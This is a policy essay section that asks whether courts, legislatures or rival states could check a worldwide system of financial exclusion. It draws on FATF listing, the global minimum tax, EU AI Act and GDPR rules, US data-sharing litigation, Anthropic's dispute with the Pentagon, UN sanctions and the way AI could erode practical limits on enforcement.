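Premise 8 is that no court, legislature or rival state would prevent a worldwide system of exclusion. Such a system would need China, the United States and almost every other country to apply the same rules. A judge in The Hague can keep using a Chinese AI model she has downloaded because China doesn't enforce American sanctions. But governments have already spread one set of financial rules nearly everywhere without a world government to impose them.

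### How one body's rules reached 206 jurisdictions

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989, sets the international standard for anti-money-laundering (AML) checks. It had 39 members in April 2022, but FATF (2022) counted 206 jurisdictions committed to its 40 Recommendations, most of them through nine regional bodies. Under the Recommendations, countries should require AML checks and freeze the assets of people on certain United Nations lists. The Recommendations aren't a treaty and no court enforces them, so each government has to write them into its own law.

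Governments check one another's work through "mutual evaluations". Assessors rate technical compliance (having the right laws) separately from effectiveness (getting results). In the current round, each country receives a list of key improvements to make within three years, according to FATF (2026).

The FATF can put a country with serious weaknesses on its "grey list", which means the country has agreed to fix them by set deadlines under the FATF's supervision. The worst cases go on a blacklist, which in October 2026 consisted of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, according to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026). The FATF calls for countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, but only for stricter checks on dealings with Myanmar.

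Côte d'Ivoire went on the grey list in October 2024. It strengthened its supervision of banks, gave investigators better access to information on who owns companies, and prosecuted more money launderers. In June 2026 the FATF decided the work was substantially complete. Assessors then visited to check that the reforms were working, and the country came off the list on 30 October, according to allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026).

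The list has force mainly because banks use it when they assess risk. Greylisting doesn't by itself oblige American banks, whose legal duties come from American law, to apply extra checks to every customer with links to the country, but an Ivorian exporter might still wait longer for a payment from abroad. In a 2021 IMF paper, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that greylisting reduced the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP. The prospect of such a loss gives governments a strong reason to adopt rules that most of them didn't write.

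### Good laws and weak enforcement

By 2022, 76% of countries had laws that the FATF considered satisfactory, up from 36% in 2012. But of the 120 countries with completed evaluations, 97% had low or moderate ratings for preventing laundering through banks and other private businesses, and only 10% supervised those businesses effectively. About half had adequate laws on revealing who really owns a company, but only 9% applied them effectively.

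Poor countries have the most difficulty. The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List* reports that the FATF's president, Giles Thomson, told a press conference in October 2026 that 84% of the outcomes assessed in the world's least developed countries had a low rating for effectiveness. The FATF plans to introduce tailored assessments for countries with little capacity.

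These ratings measure success against criminals, so they probably understate how well the rules exclude ordinary people. A bank that can't recognise a skilled launderer can still refuse a farmer who has no identity papers. In June 2026 the FATF changed one of its Recommendations so that financial sanctions wouldn't block money and goods for humanitarian aid and basic needs.

Political disagreement also limits the FATF. It suspended Russia's membership in 2023 and hasn't lifted the suspension, but it hasn't blacklisted Russia as well, which Ukraine has asked it to do. Because the FATF works by consensus, it can pressure Côte d'Ivoire much more easily than it can pressure a country with powerful allies.

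The FATF's success makes worldwide control more plausible, since nearly every government has shown it will adopt common financial rules if refusing is expensive. However, the FATF mostly spreads a duty to check customers, and governments can agree on that while disagreeing completely about whom to exclude.

### The American exemption from a worldwide tax

The global minimum tax is another rule designed to spread without a central enforcer. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed that large multinational companies should pay at least 15% tax on their profits in every country where they operate. Suppose a company earns $100 million in a country that taxes it at 5%. Leaving aside some deductions, it owes another $10 million, and three rules determine who can collect it:

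- The country where the company earned the profit can collect it through a domestic top-up tax.
- If that country doesn't, the country of the parent company can.
- If neither does, other countries where the company operates can.

A government that doesn't adopt the OECD's Pillar Two minimum tax doesn't save a company any money, because another government collects the tax instead. By August 2026 more than 60 countries had implemented the tax, according to GGI's *Cross-border Tax Planning After OECD Pillar Two* (2026). Governments will also start to review one another's tax laws, much as they do in the FATF (Mondaq's *OECD Releases New Pillar Two Guidance, Updated GIR And Framework* (2026)).

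The United States got a partial exemption from the global minimum tax by threatening to retaliate. In 2025 Congress was considering a "revenge tax" aimed at countries whose taxes it thought unfair to American companies. The Treasury asked Congress in June to drop it, after the other G7 countries agreed to exclude American companies from parts of the minimum tax (Bloomberg Government's *Treasury Deal Kills 'Revenge Tax' That Spooked Wall Street* (2025)). The wider group of 147 countries and jurisdictions accepted the exemption in January 2026. The heads of the two congressional tax committees then warned that they were ready to retaliate if countries delayed it (The Fiscal Times' *Global Minimum Tax Deal Wins Approval, With Exemptions for US* (2026)).

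Milin and Georges (2026), in *The OECD's "Side-by-Side" System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, explain that the exemption covers only taxes that parent countries and third countries could collect. An American company must still pay a domestic top-up tax in any country that has one. In other countries, it can owe less than under the global rules because American law combines its foreign profits. In their simplified example, a company earns $100 in each of two countries and pays $20 in tax in one and nothing in the other. The global rules would require another $15 for the untaxed profit. A 15% minimum on the combined $200 would require only another $10.

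Only the United States qualifies for this exemption so far, though other countries can apply in 2027 and 2028. Both the FATF and the minimum tax make it costly to stay out, but a large enough state can impose costs of its own. Such a state could also refuse to apply a worldwide exclusion list, which weakens the case for worldwide control, but it could use the same strength to escape an international limit on AI.

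### What Europe's social scoring ban covers

The European Union's AI Act bans some social scoring, the practice of rating people on their behaviour or character and treating them worse because of the rating. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, three conditions must all be met:

- Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
- The system evaluates or classifies people over a period of time, based on their social behaviour or on known, inferred or predicted personal characteristics.
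- The score leads to worse treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, or to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour.

For example, the ban would almost certainly apply to a city that used AI to score its residents on two years of unpaid bills, library fines and social media posts, then refused market stalls to those with low scores. It would still apply if the city had bought the scores from a private company. It would also apply if a human official signed off the refusals, as long as the score played a large enough part in them. It wouldn't normally apply to a bank that used a customer's past repayments to decide whether to lend to her, because the data is relevant to the decision.

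The ban has two large gaps that a controller could use. It protects people but not companies, so it would allow the company compliance scores in Zhejiang. It also covers only AI systems, and the Act's introductory text excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. A list of debtors who can't buy train tickets would therefore probably fall outside the ban, even though such a list excludes people more directly than most scores do.

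The ban has applied since February 2025, and regulators have had the power to enforce it since that August. They can fine companies up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. As of March 2026, no regulator had announced any action under the ban. The threat of fines may have deterred people from building such systems, but the regulators are also new and haven't yet shown that they can find one.

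European lawmakers have already delayed other parts of the Act. Credit scoring is legal but counts as "high-risk", which brings duties such as human oversight and risk management. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed those duties until December 2027. The same law added new bans, including one on AI-generated intimate images, so the changes haven't all favoured business.

### The right to have a person decide

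An older European law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), protects people from automated decisions whether or not the software uses AI. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that a machine makes alone, if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly serious way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, permitted by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Where a company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can still ask a human to review the decision and can contest it.

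In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score could itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender had turned down a loan applicant who had a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA said it had only supplied a number. Had the court ruled otherwise, the lender could have blamed a score it didn't understand, while SCHUFA denied having decided anything. The developers whose games disappeared from Steam faced the same difficulty, because each company in the chain blamed another.

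In February 2025 the court ruled that an Austrian customer, known as CK, was entitled to a meaningful explanation of how an automated credit check had used CK's data. Because of the check, CK couldn't get a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month.

Governments are now loosening these rules. Since early 2026 British organisations have been able to automate most important decisions, provided they tell the people affected and let them ask for human review. Stricter rules still apply to sensitive data such as health records. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. Under the proposal, a company could claim that automation was necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision.

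Rights of this kind help individuals who have the time to use them. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) object in *The Digital Gorilla* that data protection law treats harm as a series of separate violations, which leaves little room to challenge the power of a whole system. For example, a thousand customers might each win a human review without any change to the software that refused them.

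### Joining federal records in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. Since 1974 the Privacy Act has limited how federal agencies share personal records, and a separate law keeps tax returns confidential. In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to remove "information silos" and open their unclassified records to designated federal officials. In the same order he sought data from state programmes that receive federal money. The government said it wanted to find waste and fraud, but it has also used the data to locate immigrants.

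Lawsuits followed almost immediately, with mixed results:

| Records | What the government did | What the courts did |
|---|---|---|
| Social Security | Gave access to DOGE, a cost-cutting team Trump had created | A judge blocked it in March 2025, but the Supreme Court let access resume in June |
| Tax | Gave immigration officers about 47,000 people's addresses in August 2025 | One judge ruled the sharing unlawful in November, but in February 2026 an appeals court refused to block it in another case |
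| Medicaid (health cover for people on low incomes) | Sent patient data to immigration authorities in June 2025 | A judge blocked its use for 20 states in August, then allowed use of basic details such as addresses from January 2026 |
| Food aid | Demanded recipients' data from the states | A judge blocked the demand for about 20 states in October 2025 |

The courts slowed the government down. But the tax agency had already handed over the addresses by the time the judge ruled, and a court can't easily make officials forget what they have learned. Judges also depend on what the government tells them. In January 2026 the government admitted that DOGE staff had shared the Social Security Administration's data through an outside server the agency hadn't approved.

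The closest case to centralised control over commerce involved only one database. In April 2025 The New York Times reported that the Social Security Administration had added more than 6,000 living immigrants to its file of dead people. Banks and employers use that file to detect fraud, so a person listed as dead can lose her bank account, credit cards and job. The agency's acting head wrote that the immigrants' "financial lives" would end. The agency reportedly restored the records of some people who went to its offices to prove they were alive.

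In this case, a government in a democracy with independent courts deliberately used an identity record to exclude people from ordinary economic life. The list was short and the agency could correct it. Even so, a few officials used an existing file for a purpose Congress never intended, and private companies that relied on the file would have carried out much of the exclusion automatically.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

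Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense use its Claude models for every lawful purpose. It had a contract worth up to $200 million and supported most military uses, but it ruled out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The department said the government, not a supplier, should decide on lawful use.

Anthropic objected to relying on the law on the grounds that much surveillance is already legal. American agencies can buy people's location and browsing records from data brokers without a warrant. These records reveal little if nobody has time to study them, but AI could combine them into a detailed account of almost anyone's life.

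On 27 February 2026 Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that he would designate the company a "supply chain risk", a label intended for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems. He also said no business working with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal designation in March was narrower and covered the use of Claude in defence contracts.

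Anthropic sued on 9 March. On 26 March a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case.

The government tried to use its power to exclude Anthropic, which had objected to surveillance, and a judge stopped part of the attempt 17 days after the lawsuit began. But Anthropic could afford excellent lawyers and had one public decision to challenge, unlike a shopkeeper whose bank closes her account without giving a reason.

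The dispute also showed that one supplier's refusal might achieve little when the government can turn to a competitor. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department on the day Trump cut Anthropic off. OpenAI said its agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance, and soon strengthened the wording after public criticism. The government would have had a harder choice if every leading developer had insisted on the same limit.

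### Who can give orders across borders

No international body can order a government or company to stop using AI to exclude people. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue's first full meeting is planned for Geneva in July 2026. The panel reviews evidence but can't prescribe policy, and military AI is outside its remit. When the Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026, the United States was one of two countries that voted against them.

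The United States and China have begun to talk directly about AI. Axios reported that after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the American government announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. The two governments use different names for these talks. Four days after the announcement, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which no court can enforce.

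Binding orders exist in other fields. EU law applies directly in 27 countries, and the EU's court can overrule their governments. The UN Security Council can require every member state to freeze the assets of people on its sanctions lists, which is the nearest thing in law to a global power to exclude people from commerce.

Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, went on one of these lists in October 2001 as a suspected supporter of al-Qaeda. The EU froze his assets, and nobody showed him the evidence against him. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the freeze because he had had no chance to defend himself. The EU listed him again, and he won a second case in 2013. By then the Security Council's committee had removed him, eleven years after listing him. In 2009 the Security Council created an ombudsperson's office to review requests for removal from the al-Qaeda list.

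Kadi's case gives some support to both sides. A global list excluded one man for more than a decade, but a regional court refused to accept it without a fair hearing, which put pressure on the UN Security Council to change its procedure. The Council can also add a list only if none of its five permanent members vetoes it. China, Russia and the United States would therefore all have to accept, or at least not oppose, a worldwide system of exclusion, although each could still build its own domestic system.

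### Emergencies, exemptions and repeal

Legal limits are weakest when a government claims to face an emergency. The American sanctions on the International Criminal Court rest on a 1977 law that lets a president block transactions after declaring an emergency. An emergency declared over Iran in November 1979 is still in force. Congress can pass a law to end an emergency, but the president can veto it, so ending one usually takes a two-thirds vote in both houses.

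Judges sometimes limit these powers. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the 1977 law doesn't authorise tariffs, but it left the power to block payments intact. By then the government had been collecting the tariffs for about a year and had taken more than $100 billion. In Canada, too, courts found the freezing of protesters' accounts unlawful only after it had ended.

Exemptions for national security remove some systems from ordinary law. The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so its social scoring ban wouldn't stop an intelligence service from scoring people for those purposes. Sania and colleagues found that security and military institutions already escape much formal oversight of their AI systems. If a government could describe access to payments as a security matter, it might bring the whole system under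 the same exemption.

Courts can act quickly when a judge issues a temporary order, as the Anthropic and Social Security cases show. They were much slower for the victims of the automated benefit systems and for companies harmed by monopolies. In June 2025 the US Supreme Court limited judges' power to block a policy nationwide, so a judge can generally protect only those who sue. This is one reason the Medicaid order covered only 20 states. People who don't know that a system has flagged them, or can't pay a lawyer, may get no protection.

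A majority can also repeal a law. Britain needed only an ordinary Act of Parliament to change its rules on automated decisions. Changing the AI Act requires the agreement of the European Parliament and a large majority of EU governments, and they agreed on changes within two years of the Act taking effect. Constitutional rights are more durable, but they depend on independent judges. After 2015, Poland's government filled the constitutional court with allies and changed how the country chose judges. The EU imposed fines and withheld money, and voters removed the government in 2023, but its successor has spent years repairing the courts.

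These limits still have some use. A government that wanted to exclude people nationwide quickly would have to overcome opposition from judges, legislators and voters at the same time. But it could also overcome them one at a time over ten years, and each change might look small.

### Limits that depend on effort

In 2012 the US Supreme Court considered a case in which police had used a device attached to a suspect's car to track it for four weeks. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers, "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical." Following a car for a month used to take a team of officers, so the police did it only in important cases, and no law was needed to stop them from following everyone.

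AI could remove many protections of this kind. Anthropic's argument about purchased data concerns one of them. Another is the gap between the FATF's rules and their enforcement, which exists because many countries have the laws but lack skilled people to apply them. If cheap software could monitor every bank in Côte d'Ivoire, rules that are now mostly unenforced might start to work. That would help catch fraudsters, but it would also allow a later government to refuse far more people under the same laws.

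Human review could become a formality. An official who checks 1,000 automated refusals in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each. She can't investigate anything in that time, but her check may still satisfy a rule that requires a person to be involved. Sania and colleagues call procedures like this "symbolic safeguards".

AI could also overwhelm the tribunals that hear appeals. Imagine a tribunal with 100 judges who each decide four cases a day for 220 days a year, or 88,000 cases in total. If a system refuses a million people a year and 5% appeal, the tribunal can hear all 50,000 cases. AI could help more people appeal by writing their appeals at almost no cost, but if half of the million appealed, the backlog would grow by 412,000 cases a year. The tribunal might decide cases faster and more consistently if it used AI too. However, if it used the same model as the agency that refused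 people, it could repeat the agency's mistakes.

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues point out that the rules on giving reasons and on judicial review still assume human officials. Court orders also depend on people to carry them out. When a judge tells a ministry to restore a woman's account, a civil servant who ignores the order can face punishment, and a minister who wants it ignored needs the civil servant's cooperation. If a ruler ran the payment system with AI loyal only to him, the judge might have nobody to order except the ruler.

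Slow change has protected people as well. The EU's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law, but social scoring had not become common in Europe by then. If AI improved as much in six months as it now does in several years, a controller could build a system before legislators understood it.

Vetoes, constitutional rights and the self-interest of other states depend much less on labour. China wouldn't enforce an American list just because enforcement had become cheap. Its refusal would matter less if the United States gained such a large lead in AI that China could no longer resist its demands, or if both governments wanted the same people excluded.
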